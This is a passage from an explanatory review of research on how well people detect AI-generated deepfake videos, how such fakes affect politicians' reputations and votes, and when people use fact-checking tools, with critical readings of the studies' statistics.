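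Better fakes may not explain all of that decline, because the 2021 participants knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the right answer after each one. A separate experiment with 302 people gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same improved fakes with either an actor's voice or a cloned one. People recognized 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a cloned voice.

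Genuine footage can also make a fake voice more convincing. Groh and colleagues played 206 people genuine speeches, half of them with an actor's voice in place of the president's. Participants thought 55% of the voices were an actor's when they only heard the recordings, and 45% when they also saw the genuine footage. The footage made them more likely to accept both real and fake voices.

All these participants were looking for fakes, but in the last experiment the researchers asked 200 people only what came to mind after each clip. Those participants voiced suspicion about 32% of the fake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. This setup is closer to ordinary viewing, although participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each item, much longer than most people spend on a clip in a feed.

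Detection rates also depend heavily on who is watching. Groh and colleagues reused 12 clips from the Warren researchers' 2020 study, and their participants classified about 84% of them correctly, compared with an average of 55% in the original sorting task. Groh's participants had to watch at least 15 seconds before answering, and most had already seen several deepfakes.

### Seven newer generators

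For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) assembled 271 real and 2,420 synthetic videos of a single person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. They made the synthetic videos with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. An AI model described each real video, and the generators produced matching clips from the descriptions. Three of the generators also made clips by animating the first frame of a real video.

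Student volunteers, mostly from technical universities, then judged 30 silent five-second clips per session. Ten came from DF26 and ten from each of two other collections, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, whose fakes mostly alter or animate a face instead of creating a whole scene. Half the clips from each collection were real. The researchers collected 232 sessions. They did not record who took part, but estimate from the timing that about 118 people did.

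The students identified 52.6% of the fakes in DF26, compared with 74.5% in CelebDF++ and 69.8% in DeepSpeak v2. They correctly identified 76.0% of the real DF26 clips as real, so their overall accuracy on DF26 was about 64%.

Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% detection rate for fakes as barely above chance, but chance is 50% only for someone who calls half of all clips fake. These students called just 24% of the real clips fake, so they were still more than twice as likely to call a clip fake when it was. Their truth sensitivity, calculated from z-scores, was about 0.77 for DF26 and 1.35 for CelebDF++, so they were much worse at judging DF26 but had not lost the ability altogether.

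The same people judged all three collections in one sitting, so the drop is good evidence that the newer clips are harder to judge. Comparisons between studies are less reliable. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, showed 1,901 undergraduates face-swap videos from a collection published in 2020. The students recognized 50% of the fakes and 75% of the real clips, almost exactly the same rates as the DF26 volunteers, who saw fakes made with far newer technology.

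Two other papers report better detection. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people recognized 72% of deepfakes and 79% of real videos. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), a real video got a higher authenticity rating than a fake in about 93% of possible pairs. But the researchers averaged each video's ratings across viewers, which cancels out many individual mistakes, so a single viewer would do worse.

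Within DF26, detection varied enormously from one generator to another.

| Generator | Made from | Called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Text | 76.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | Text | 75.2% |
| Kling 3.0 | Text | 58.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 52.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | Text | 47.5% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Real first frame | 46.0% |
| LTX 2.3 | Text | 45.4% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Text | 42.7% |
| Wan 2.2 | Real first frame | 33.6% |
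| LTX 2.3 | Real first frame | 25.2% |
| None (real clips) | | 24.0% |

Each generator's rate is based on roughly 100 to 130 answers, so its margin of error is about 9 points. The underlying counts give an overall rate of 51.1% for the fakes, slightly below the headline figure.

Students called the animated LTX 2.3 clips fake about as often as they called real clips fake, so their answers show no sign that they could tell the two apart. The researchers made each clip with this open-source model in about three minutes on one high-end processor. Automatic detectors identified the clips comparatively easily, so the clips do contain traces of their origin, but apparently not ones that people can see.

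Newer or more popular generators did not always produce more deceptive clips. People identified clips from Wan 2.6 as fake more often than clips from the older Wan 2.2. Grok Imagine scored highest of the seven generators on a public leaderboard of viewer preferences, but people identified its clips as fake most often. A forger wants a clip that looks like ordinary footage, which may be less attractive than the clips viewers prefer on a leaderboard.

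### Doubt about real footage

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people with no professional background in AI or video to judge whether 36 silent clips of film scenes, historical footage and nature were real or AI-generated. Half were real, and participants recognized 64% of those, but only about 48% of the real nature scenes.

Viewers in this study recognized 79% of the synthetic clips, which the researchers made by animating images with an earlier LTX model. The recognition rate for LTX 2.3 was 25%, which suggests rapid improvement, although the two studies used different subjects and viewers.

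Participants in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues called 36% of the real clips and about 57% of the synthetic ones AI-generated. That is about 47% of all clips, slightly less than the true half, so the overall figures don't support the study's conclusion that people generally lean toward assuming that video is synthetic. People may lean that way for nature scenes. *Sure Enough to Share?* found no clear lean either way among 973 Americans, who recognized 63% of human-made clips and 62% of AI-generated ones. In both studies, people still doubted more than a third of the genuine footage.

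Seeing AI video seems to make people doubt real video more. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, ran a two-part experiment with 100 people. One group first watched clearly labeled AI-generated videos, while the other watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The group that had seen AI videos doubted the later ones more and felt less confident in its judgments. Because the AI videos were labeled, this doubt did not come from discovering a deception. But the second part contained no fakes, so the experiment can't show whether people had become better at catching them or merely more suspicious.

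Warnings can have a similar effect. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told people that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% flagged only the fake, while nearly half flagged more than one video. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) reports that people's eye movements changed once they knew videos could be fake, even when the videos were real.

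Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested how this suspicion affects genuine evidence. They filmed an actor playing a local official who admits taking a bribe. On a scale from −3 to 3, people who saw the real recording rated his guilt at 2.18 on average. A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered this to 1.49, but did not clearly increase belief that this particular video was fake. A politician might therefore benefit from the liar's dividend even if few people believe the footage is fake.

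### Overconfidence and sharing

Participants in *Sure Enough to Share?* predicted their own scores before judging 18 clips of everyday scenes. On average they expected to get 62% right, and they did. But the average participant also expected to beat 63 out of 100 American adults, which was about 13 too many.

The worst-scoring quarter got 45% right after expecting 59%, but much of that gap was probably bad luck rather than overconfidence, because the test had only 18 clips. With an average accuracy of 62.5%, luck alone would produce roughly 70% of the variation in scores. On a second set of clips, the bottom quarter would probably average about 57%, close to what they had predicted. The best scorers, who got 82% right after expecting 64%, likewise underestimated themselves less than it appears.

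Confidence in individual judgments may matter more for what spreads. The more people's confidence exceeded their accuracy, the more willing they were to send the clips to family or friends. Each standard deviation of overconfidence was associated with an increase of about a third of a point on the seven-point sharing scale. This pattern held for clips that people took to be human-made, but more overconfident people were less willing to share clips they took to be AI. Someone who wrongly feels sure that a clip is real may see no reason not to share it.

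These are only correlations, though, and frequent use of AI tools correlated more strongly with sharing, at about 0.6 points. Some people may simply enjoy sharing such clips. Viewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, people felt just as sure about deepfakes as about real videos, although they were wrong about the deepfakes more often.

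### Which traits help, and what is known about politics

Neither the DF26 study nor *Synthetic Realities* reports results by personal traits or politics. Three of the other studies measured at least some traits.

| Study | What went with better detection | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues | More reflective thinking | Recorded, but no detection results by party |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | More reflective thinking, a less positive mood, mastery of technology | Not measured |
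| *Sure Enough to Share?* | Being younger, using AI tools more, claiming more AI literacy | Recorded; Republicans scored lower than Democrats |

The advantages are small. In 2021, each correct answer on a three-question reflection test was associated with accuracy about 2 percentage points higher. All the traits that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues measured, together with age, gender and whether the videos had sound, explained only about 10% of the differences between people. Digital literacy made no clear difference here, although it had mattered most in the Warren researchers' sorting task.

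The lower scores of Republicans in *Sure Enough to Share?* are weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because clips of cooking or hurricanes favor neither party. The comparison also did not adjust for age, and older people scored lower too, so age may explain some of the gap.

Groh and colleagues came closest to testing motivated reasoning. In their 2021 experiment, 255 Democrats and 246 Republicans judged speeches by Trump and Biden. The researchers had planned to test whether motivated reasoning plays a larger part in video than in other formats, but they left the analysis out because they said it would not test motivated reasoning directly. Their objection is reasonable, since different prior information could produce the same pattern. Still, the result would have shown whether partisans disagree more about a video than about its transcript, which is hard to learn from other published work.

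In the 2023 data, the real video that people most often misjudged was Obama's hot-mic remark to Medvedev, which had divided the parties in 2020. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by almost three to one in this experiment, so Democrats' reluctance to believe the clip could explain the result, but so could the clip's strangeness. Clark and Lewandowsky also cite research in which people were less likely to spot a deepfake when they agreed with its content.

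### Missing a fake and believing its message

Most detection studies measure only whether viewers think a clip is genuine, which is separate from whether they believe its message. The people in the DF26 clips moved their lips but made no sound, so the students who thought the clips were real had no message to believe or reject.

People can also accept the message of a clip they know is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky made a deepfake of the official's confession and told 75 people beforehand that it was fake. Of the 52 who agreed that it was, 54% still judged him guilty because of what he said in the video. In a control group that watched a version with the confession covered by background noise, only 12% did. A later experiment used fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer admitting to eating meat. With a warning, 56% of participants believed the confession because of the video, compared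 with 88% without one.

The size of this effect outside the laboratory is uncertain. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have answered as they would about a film character, because the official and the influencer were fictional and participants had no other information about them. Voters usually know more about a real candidate, which should make it easier for them to disregard a fake.

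If visible and audible flaws disappear, viewers can judge a clip only by what the speaker says, who posted it and what they already think of the speaker. In the Trump and Biden experiments, people who saw only transcripts classified just 57% to 58% of the speeches correctly, which gives an idea of how well viewers could judge from the words alone. They may do even worse outside the experiments, because some of the fake speeches were written to contradict the president's politics, and a forger who wants to be believed would avoid that.

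The source of a video can help viewers more than the words. Viewers of "King James" can see from Paxton's on-screen approval that an opponent made it, however good the footage is, but a video from an anonymous account has no such clue.

Prior opinion also matters more as convincing fakes become common. Suppose one voter thinks there is a 40% chance that Talarico gave a certain speech, and another thinks there is a 10% chance (these figures are invented). If he gave it, footage is certain to appear. If he didn't, someone posts a flawless fake with probability *f*. After seeing the clip, a voter whose starting probability was *q* should believe that he gave the speech with probability

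*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

When fakes are hard to make, *f* might be 1%, and the voters end up 99% and 92% sure. If *f* rises to 50%, they end up 57% and 18% sure. The gap between them grows from 7 points to 39, although the clip looks the same and neither voter is using motivated reasoning. A source that both voters trust not to post fakes would bring *f* back down. If they trust different sources, the same clip may be strong evidence to one and almost worthless to the other.

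## Deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma: whose opinion moves?

A viewer who recognizes a fake may still think less of the politician in it. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tracked people's opinions for several days after they watched a deepfake. Viewers largely recognized the deepfakes as fake, but the politicians' ratings still fell, mainly among people who had liked them beforehand.

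### Two speeches out of character

In a 2021 experiment, researchers randomly assigned more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands to watch either a genuine political address or a deepfake. Petrova (2026) describes both fakes in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. The American one showed Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol and suggesting that Americans needed to fight to win their country back. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech about protecting Dutch traditions. Both speeches contradicted the politicians' public records. Voice actors supplied the audio, and the video had minor glitches.

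Participants answered questions at the start, two days later, and three days after that. Some read a media literacy warning with tips on spotting fabricated news before watching. Others read a fact-check immediately after watching, which rebutted the false statements point by point.

In both countries, people found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine addresses. This agrees with the group's 2022 experiment, in which far fewer people accepted a deepfake of Pelosi when its message was out of character. Opinions of Pelosi and Buma still dropped, but had largely recovered by the last survey. Seeing the deepfake twice further damaged Pelosi's reputation but did not make her supposed remarks more believable. The harm was limited to the speaker, as Americans did not become more supportive of the Capitol riot after hearing the fake Pelosi sympathize with it.

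The fact-checks made people even less likely to believe the deepfakes, but did not restore the politicians' ratings. The media literacy warnings had almost no effect. In the earlier experiment with fake scandals about sex, corruption and prejudice, however, a journalistic fact-check removed much or all of the damage. Perhaps more viewers had believed those scandals, so correcting that belief also removed their reason for disliking the politician. Most people who saw the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes already had doubts, so the fact-checks had less to correct.

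### How a doubted video can do harm

Some of the damage could come from viewers who still thought the clip might be real. To use invented numbers, suppose a supporter rates Pelosi 6 on a seven-point scale, would rate her 2 if she had really sided with the rioters, and thinks there is a 20% chance that she did. The weighted average is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, so the supporter could reasonably lower the rating by 0.8 points while thinking that the clip is probably fake.

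If this explanation is right, anything that reduces belief should also repair some of the damage. If a fact-check cut the chance from 20% to 10%, the supporter's rating should rise to 5.6, undoing half of the fall. The real fact-checks reduced belief, but ratings did not recover, and the second viewing hurt Pelosi without increasing belief. Both results suggest that at least part of the harm did not depend on belief. The speech may have left people with an unpleasant association. But if the fact-checks lowered belief only slightly, the expected recovery would have been small and easy to miss.

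Clark and Lewandowsky found similar harm to the fictional official in their bribery experiment. They asked people whether he was suitable for a public position, on a scale from −3 to 3, with higher scores meaning less suitable. People who had read a warning that his confession was a deepfake gave him an average of 1.45, while those who saw a version with the confession covered by noise gave him 0.13. Some people did not believe the warning, so lingering belief in the confession explains part of this difference too.

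### Supporters fell and opponents hardly moved

The deepfakes lowered ratings most among people who had supported the politician at the start. People who already disliked Pelosi or Buma barely changed their ratings. Petrova does not give the size of either change, but this pattern narrows the gap between the two sides. In an invented example, if supporters' average rating falls from 5.8 to 5.2 and opponents' falls from 1.7 to 1.6, the gap shrinks from 4.1 points to 3.6. If the deepfake had instead deepened opponents' dislike, lowering their average to 1.1 while supporters stayed at 5.8, the gap would have grown to 4.7.

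The result therefore goes against the idea that fakes mainly strengthen opinions people already hold. The study did not directly test reinforcement as defined for belief, because it did not compare better and worse versions of the same fake. A more convincing fake of Pelosi might have lowered her supporters' opinion of her even more, or persuaded some of the opponents who doubted this one.

The supporters' reaction is surprising if motivated reasoning mainly protects one's own side. Pelosi's supporters could easily have defended her, since the speech was absurd and the voice slightly off. But this deepfake also set party loyalty against political values, though the two usually push American partisans in the same direction. A loyal Democrat who was appalled by the riot would want to keep a good opinion of Pelosi but would also dislike anyone who excused it. The fall in supporters' opinion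 of her suggests that loyalty did not fully protect her. An attack on Pelosi for something Democrats approve of might not have lowered their opinion.

The comparison group could exaggerate how far supporters' opinion of Pelosi fell. If the researchers compared them with people who watched the genuine address, some of the difference may be because that address pleased her supporters, while opponents would have had less reason to warm to her.

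### Were the opponents' ratings too low to fall?

According to Petrova, opponents' opinions hardly moved mostly because they were already entirely negative, which researchers call a floor effect. Suppose 60% of opponents already give Pelosi the lowest possible rating of 1 and the other 40% give her a 3, for an average of 1.8. If the deepfake takes 0.6 points off every rating that can fall, the opponents' average drops by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 points, compared with 0.6 for supporters. The difference would then be due entirely to the scale, since both groups reacted equally strongly to the video.

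A simple check would be to look only at opponents whose first rating was above the minimum. If their ratings fell as far as supporters' did, the floor would explain the pattern; if not, opponents must have reacted differently.

Some opponents had reason to rate the politician higher after seeing the deepfake. A Republican who sympathized with the rioters would have heard Pelosi agree with him, and might have liked her a little more. In the Netherlands, Buma's critics would have included left-wing voters whom the speech repelled and anti-immigration voters whom it might have attracted. These changes could cancel out, leaving an average change close to zero. The floor explanation predicts no such increases, so counting the opponents whose ratings rose would help distinguish the two explanations.

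In an earlier Dutch experiment, people outside a politician's party started with opinions of him in the middle of the scale. For *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020) made a deepfake of a leading politician from the Christian Democratic party, the CDA. In October 2019 they showed 278 people either the deepfake or the original clip. In the five-second fake, the politician joked that, as Christ would say, "don't crucify me for it". The table gives the average opinion of him on a seven-point scale.

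| Voted CDA in the past five years | After the original clip | After the deepfake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4.95 | 4.89 | −0.06 |
| No | 4.54 | 4.12 | −0.42 |

People who had not voted for the CDA thought less of Buma after seeing the deepfake, as one would expect if opponents' opinions drop when they still have room to fall. But many of these people were probably indifferent to the CDA rather than opposed to it, since Dutch voters have many parties to choose from.

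The CDA voters' opinions hardly changed, unlike those of Buma's supporters in the later experiment. Dobber and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning protected them from the deepfake's influence. The evidence is weak because only 60 participants were CDA voters. The effects on the two groups differed by 0.36 points, with a margin of error of about 0.54, so the deepfake could have hurt the politician's standing equally in both.

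The clearest fall in the politician's ratings was among nonreligious people, although the researchers had expected the joke to offend Christians most. Among the 24 CDA voters who prayed at least once a week, those who saw the deepfake also rated him lower (4.72) than those who saw the original clip (5.43). This would fit the idea that supporters turn against a politician who offends their values. However, the reported p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, and the researchers examined several subgroups before reaching this one.

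Viewers also seem to have been less suspicious of this deepfake. Of the 84 people who gave it a low score for credibility or authenticity, only 12 said someone had probably manipulated it. Many of the others complained about politicians in general. Three-quarters of those who saw the fake had never heard of deepfakes. The politician may therefore have lost standing because people believed he had made the joke, whereas Pelosi and Buma lost standing among people who mostly doubted the footage.

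*Beyond Credibility* adds only a little support for the floor explanation, through an unplanned analysis of opinions about Ursula von der Leyen. Opponents of immigration judged her more harshly after the deepfake, and her average ratings were near the middle of the scale, so they had room to fall. The explanation is plausible for Pelosi because most Americans had firm opinions about her. It is less convincing for Buma, because people who dislike a moderate politician in a multiparty system are less likely to give him the lowest score.

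### A ballot measure with no party attached

A Utah Valley University study, *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026), avoided existing opinions of politicians by asking 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional federal housing assistance initiative. According to the university's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026), the researchers invented the measure to limit partisan bias. They sorted participants into likely yes, likely no and undecided voters, then randomly assigned people within each group to one of four videos. Two of the videos supported the measure and two opposed it, and one of each pair was synthetic. Afterwards, participants read the ballot text again and said how they would vote.

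The real and synthetic videos used the same scripts. TechBuzz News (2026) reports that the team filmed two researchers reciting a script, then used AI to replace one researcher's face and voice with the other's. They did this in a weekend with cheap or free software on a student's old laptop.

*'You can't tell'* (Nielson, 2026) reports that about 50% of people who watched a real video changed their answer, compared with about 55% of those who watched a synthetic one. The difference was not statistically significant, and the university concluded that deepfakes are "just as effective" as authentic videos.

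The sample was too small to show that synthetic and real videos changed answers at the same rate. If about 316 people saw each kind of video, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the rate for synthetic videos could be anywhere from 3 points lower to 13 points higher than the rate for real ones. To show that the two rates were within 5 points of each other, the researchers would have needed roughly 3,400 people.

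The way the study measured change is a bigger problem. Amacher and colleagues counted how far each person's answer moved but ignored the direction, so someone who moved toward the video's position counted the same as someone who moved away from it. Suppose 100 people watch a video supporting a proposal, and 45 move one step toward yes and 5 move one step toward no. Another 100 people watch a different version, and 30 move one step toward yes and 25 move one step toward no. The Utah study's method would rate the second version as slightly more effective because it changed 55 answers rather than 50, even though its net effect was only 5 steps toward yes, compared with 40 for the first.

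The study also had no group that answered twice without watching a video in between. People had never heard of the housing measure before the survey, so many may have given a slightly different answer the second time anyway. A shift from "very likely" to "likely" to vote yes counts as a change of opinion, although the vote stays the same.

The researchers could have learned more from the same data by keeping the direction of each change. They knew beforehand how everyone intended to vote, so they could have tested whether the synthetic videos won over opponents or only made supporters more certain. Ignoring the direction makes these two results look alike.

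### How many people noticed

After the second vote, the researchers told participants that the video might be synthetic and asked what they thought. Of those who had watched a synthetic video, 16.4% said it was definitely or probably a deepfake and 58.7% said it was real, which leaves about 25% unsure. TechBuzz News tells readers that there is "roughly an 84% chance you would believe it", but that figure includes the participants who were unsure.

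As with the DF26 clips, the detection rate means little without the answers about the real videos. Across all participants, 19.3% of the answers were "deepfake". If half the participants saw each kind of video, about 22% of those who saw a real one must have called it a deepfake, slightly more than for the synthetic videos. The difference could be due to chance, but participants showed no truth sensitivity. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) likewise reports that people recognized the real videos as real only about half the time.

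Democrats, Republicans and independents each identified between 15% and 19% of the synthetic videos. With perhaps 100 viewers from each group, the study could have missed a difference of nearly 10 points. The videos also gave none of the groups a reason to want them to be real or fake.

The university also warned that the most confident people were the most likely to be wrong. Among people who were very or extremely confident about a synthetic video, 58% were wrong and 16% were right. Those figures are almost the same as for everyone who watched one, so highly confident people seem to have been neither more nor less accurate than viewers overall.

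People's failure to notice that the speakers were synthetic matters less here than it would if the speakers had been politicians. They were strangers arguing for or against a housing policy, and an argument can be equally good whoever makes it. A viewer persuaded by the argument could still be right about housing despite being mistaken about who had spoken. But viewers could learn something about Pelosi from her supposed sympathy for the rioters only if she had really expressed it. The Utah result is good evidence that a cheap synthetic presenter can pass unnoticed, but we can infer little from it about how much an invented confession would damage a candidate.

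### From a lower rating to a different vote

A deepfake can lower a politician's rating without changing any votes. A voter who rates her party's candidate 70 out of 100 and the opponent 30 will still vote for the same person if a fake lowers her candidate's rating by 4.5 points, the fall estimated in the 2021 draft of the Warren study. A voter who rates the two candidates 52 and 50 would change sides after the same fall. The average change in opinion is therefore of little use for estimating changes in votes unless we also know how many people were close to switching. The Irish results also varied by target, as the fakes reduced people's desire to vote for Simon Harris but had no effect on voting intentions for Mary Lou McDonald.

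A drop in opinion among a politician's supporters could matter more than an equal drop among opponents, because supporters' votes are the ones the politician can lose. A disappointed American partisan might stay home rather than vote for the other party. Dutch voters have more alternatives, and Dobber and colleagues note that voters in multiparty systems tend to switch among parties they already find acceptable. However, their deepfake of Buma did not clearly lower opinions of his party, the CDA. Its average rating on a scale from 0 to 10 was 4.46 after the fake and 4.76 after the original clip, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people who thought less of Buma might therefore still have voted for his party.

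Opinions of Pelosi and Buma had largely recovered five days after the experiment began, so a single viewing weeks before an election would probably change few votes. A deepfake released the day before could reach people who vote before their opinions recover. Campaigns can also show an ad many times. A second viewing further damaged opinions of Pelosi, which suggests that repetition could slow the recovery, but the experiment did not test more than two viewings.

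## A free "verify" button: who uses it?

A fact-check can correct only the people who look at it. Those who don't look may think it isn't worth the effort, may never have wondered whether the claim was true, or may prefer not to find out. In *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025) removed nearly all of the effort by giving people a button that revealed whether a news item was true. They recorded which items people used it on.

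### Three theories of when people check

According to the value-of-information theory, people check when the answer is worth more to them than the trouble of getting it. Suppose a woman thinks a news item has probability *p* of being true, and earns a bonus *b* if she judges it correctly. Without checking, she gives the likelier answer and is wrong with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*), the smaller of the two numbers. A reliable check removes that risk, so it is worth

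*b* × min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

With a 20-cent bonus, checking is worth 10 cents to someone who has no idea whether the item is true, and 2 cents to someone who is 90% sure. Bonuses should therefore increase checking. Bodishtianu and colleagues also expected people to check more when an item interested them personally, because the truth would matter more to them.

People can't examine everything they read, so the limited-attention theory predicts that they will check less when they have already heard of an item or when it looks easy to judge, and more when it seems important to society.

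If motivated reasoning drives checking, people check to protect what they already believe. They would therefore check unwelcome claims more often, hoping to refute them, and welcome claims less often, because the answer might disappoint them.

These predictions overlap. The formula above also predicts that people will skip items that look easy, since someone who feels sure expects to gain little from checking. And a motivated person might check a congenial claim for the pleasure of being proved right. The bonus gives a cleaner test, because only the value-of-information theory clearly predicts that it will affect checking.

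### Two unused presses

In October 2023, the researchers asked 662 Americans on Prolific to judge 18 news items as true or false. Each item had a headline, a short introduction and a picture, and came from Snopes, a fact-checking site that had rated it entirely true or entirely false. Six items favored Democrats, such as the claim that about a quarter of the national debt dated from Trump's presidency. Six favored Republicans, such as the claim that the Biden administration planned to ban gas stoves. The other six favored neither party.

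The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, which differed in pay and in whether they had the button. The button showed either "True" or "False" and worked for up to nine items, so nobody could check more than half of them.

| Pay | Button | Items checked | Items judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | No | | 53.6% |
| $3, plus 20 cents per correct answer | No | | 54.2% |
| $3 | Yes | 40.1% | 72.1% |
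| $3, plus 20 cents per correct answer | Yes | 38.8% | 72.5% |

People with the button checked about seven items on average and left two presses unused. Pressing it took hardly any extra time, since they had to spend at least 15 seconds on every item and answer seven questions about it anyway. Some may have been saving presses for a harder item that never came.

The bonus did not increase checking. People who could earn it checked 1.3 percentage points fewer items than those who couldn't, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so any increase was probably smaller than 2 points. A follow-up experiment raised the bonus to $1 per correct answer, which made each skipped check worth up to 50 cents, and still found no significant increase.

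Bodishtianu and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the value-of-information theory. People may instead have been overconfident and valued the information correctly given that confidence. A participant who is 95% confident expects to gain only 1 cent by checking when a correct answer earns a 20-cent bonus, even if her judgments are no more accurate than chance.

This could explain why Graham and Porter (2025), in *Increasing Demand for Fact-Checking*, had more success with money. They found that very small payments, social pressure and appeals to civic duty all made people more willing to read fact-checks. Someone paid to read a fact-check has a reason to read it however sure she feels, while a bonus for accuracy gives her a reason only if she doubts her own answer.

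### Items people thought they knew

Familiarity discouraged checking more than any other factor measured. People were about 20 percentage points less likely to check an item they had already heard of. Checking fell by 5 to 10 percentage points with each extra point on the scale for how easy an item seemed to judge, and rose by 3 to 5 percentage points with each extra point for social importance.

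People also checked slightly more when they expected to discuss the item with family or friends, perhaps because they didn't want to look foolish or mislead someone close to them. Personal interest and plans to repost the item made no clear difference.

Having heard of an item or finding it easy was a poor reason to skip the button, because people in the groups without it were hardly more accurate on such items. People who had the button checked true and false items about equally often.

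These are correlations, so in early 2025 the researchers varied familiarity themselves. They invited back the people who had used the button without a bonus, and 111 of about 168 returned. Half of the 18 items were ones they had judged 16 months earlier, and half were new. Having already seen an item reduced checking by 15 percentage points.

However, everyone had received the correct answers at the end of the original experiment, with links to explanations. Anyone who still remembered an answer had no need to press the button, so the drop could partly reflect knowledge rather than familiarity. Withholding the answers for some of the repeated items until after the second session would have made the experiment more convincing.

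If familiarity alone has this effect, people become less likely to check a fake each time they see it. Bodishtianu and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms concentrate on the first few posts that spread a false story. After a clip like "King James" has been on the news for a week, many people will feel they already know about it, whether or not they have learned that it is synthetic.

### How much the button helped

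Among people without a bonus, the button raised average accuracy from 53.6% to 72.1%, an increase of 18.5 percentage points, or about 35% in relative terms.

The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, an improvement of "over 40%". It appears to come from an analysis of 6,048 judgments, which is the number made by the 336 people in the two groups with the button (336 × 18). The analysis therefore seems to compare the items these people checked with the items they didn't. Accuracy was 39 to 41 percentage points higher on the checked items, which is the benefit of pressing the button for a particular item. The 18.5-point figure is the benefit of having the button available, whether or not people pressed it.

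The two figures are consistent. A difference of 39 points implies that people judged about 96% of checked items and 57% of unchecked items correctly. The 57% is close to the 54% that people managed without the button, so having the button made almost no difference for items they chose not to check. If everyone had used all nine presses with the same success, average accuracy would have been about 77%.

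Checking a new political video is unlikely to work this well. Snopes had already investigated every item in the experiment, and the button showed the Snopes verdict in one word. Participants also knew that the verdict was reliable, whereas someone checking a video on the day it comes out has to find a source and decide whether to trust it.

### Do partisans check what they dislike?

Democrats seemed to check selectively. Compared with independents, they checked Republican-leaning items more than neutral ones, by 7 to 9 percentage points. Bodishtianu and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to defend existing beliefs. They found no matching tendency among Republicans to check Democratic-leaning items.

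But only 18% of the sample were Republicans, so about 60 of them had the button. Estimates of how much more they checked Democratic-leaning items range from −2 to 3 points, with margins of error of 10 to 13 points. Republicans could have been as selective as Democrats, or more so, without the experiment detecting it.

The evidence about Democrats is also weaker than it looks. Again compared with independents, they checked Democratic-leaning items 4 to 5 points more than neutral ones. This increase was not statistically significant, but it differed from the increase for Republican-leaning items by only 3 to 5 points, a gap that could easily be chance. Democrats may just have been more curious about political claims, whichever side they favored.

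An earlier pair of experiments, reported in *Trust, Then Verify* (Walter, Edgerly and Saucier, 2021), found no clear selectivity in either direction. Americans read an interview with the head of an invented group that campaigned for either gun control or gun rights. The interview contained four false statements, and the researchers then offered participants a fact-check of it.

In the first experiment, 128 of 236 people accepted the offer to verify. About 56% of them appear to have read an article that went against their party's position, but the imbalance could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In the second, 45% of people who had read an uncongenial article accepted, compared with 42% of those who had read a congenial one. With 171 participants, the second experiment could have missed a real difference of 7 to 9 points.

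Walter and colleagues also found that people who trusted the speaker were more likely to read the fact-check, the opposite of what one would expect if people checked mainly out of doubt. They distinguish checking to become better informed from checking to have one's views affirmed. Since readers trusted congenial speakers more, checking for affirmation could have canceled out any extra checking of uncongenial articles. But the link between trust and checking may also reflect interest in the topic, since readers who cared about guns may have both engaged more with the speaker and wanted to read more about the subject.

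People with strong views may also avoid fact-checking. *The Demand for Fact-Checking* (2021) offered more than 8,000 Americans a politics newsletter and told some of them that fact-checkers would review its stories. This made moderates more interested in the newsletter and people with strong ideological views less interested. Overall, fact-checking hardly changed demand for a newsletter from the reader's own side, even though people expected the fact-checked version to be more accurate.

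Selective checking affects how far apart the two sides end up. In the invented example of the Talarico sermon, 69% of people who found the better fake congenial accepted it, compared with 50% of those who found it uncongenial. Suppose everyone who checks the clip then rejects it. If 40% of each side checks, acceptance falls to 41% and 30%, and the gap shrinks from 19 points to 11. If 36% check on the side that likes the clip and 44% on the other, acceptance falls to 44% and 28%, a gap of 16 points. If 40% of those who dislike the clip check it and nobody on the other side does, the gap grows to 39 points.

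### Asking Grok

Users on X can ask an AI model about a post by tagging the model in a reply, which is close to a public verify button. *@Grok Is This True?* collected 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok or Perplexity from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true for Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to request checks of posts by Republicans.

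For Democrats, this fits the idea that people check the other side. Republicans did the opposite, which suggests something about the posts attracted requests from everyone. Both AI models rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, so users may have been responding to doubtful claims. Republican posts may also have reached more people. The study's summary does not separate these explanations.

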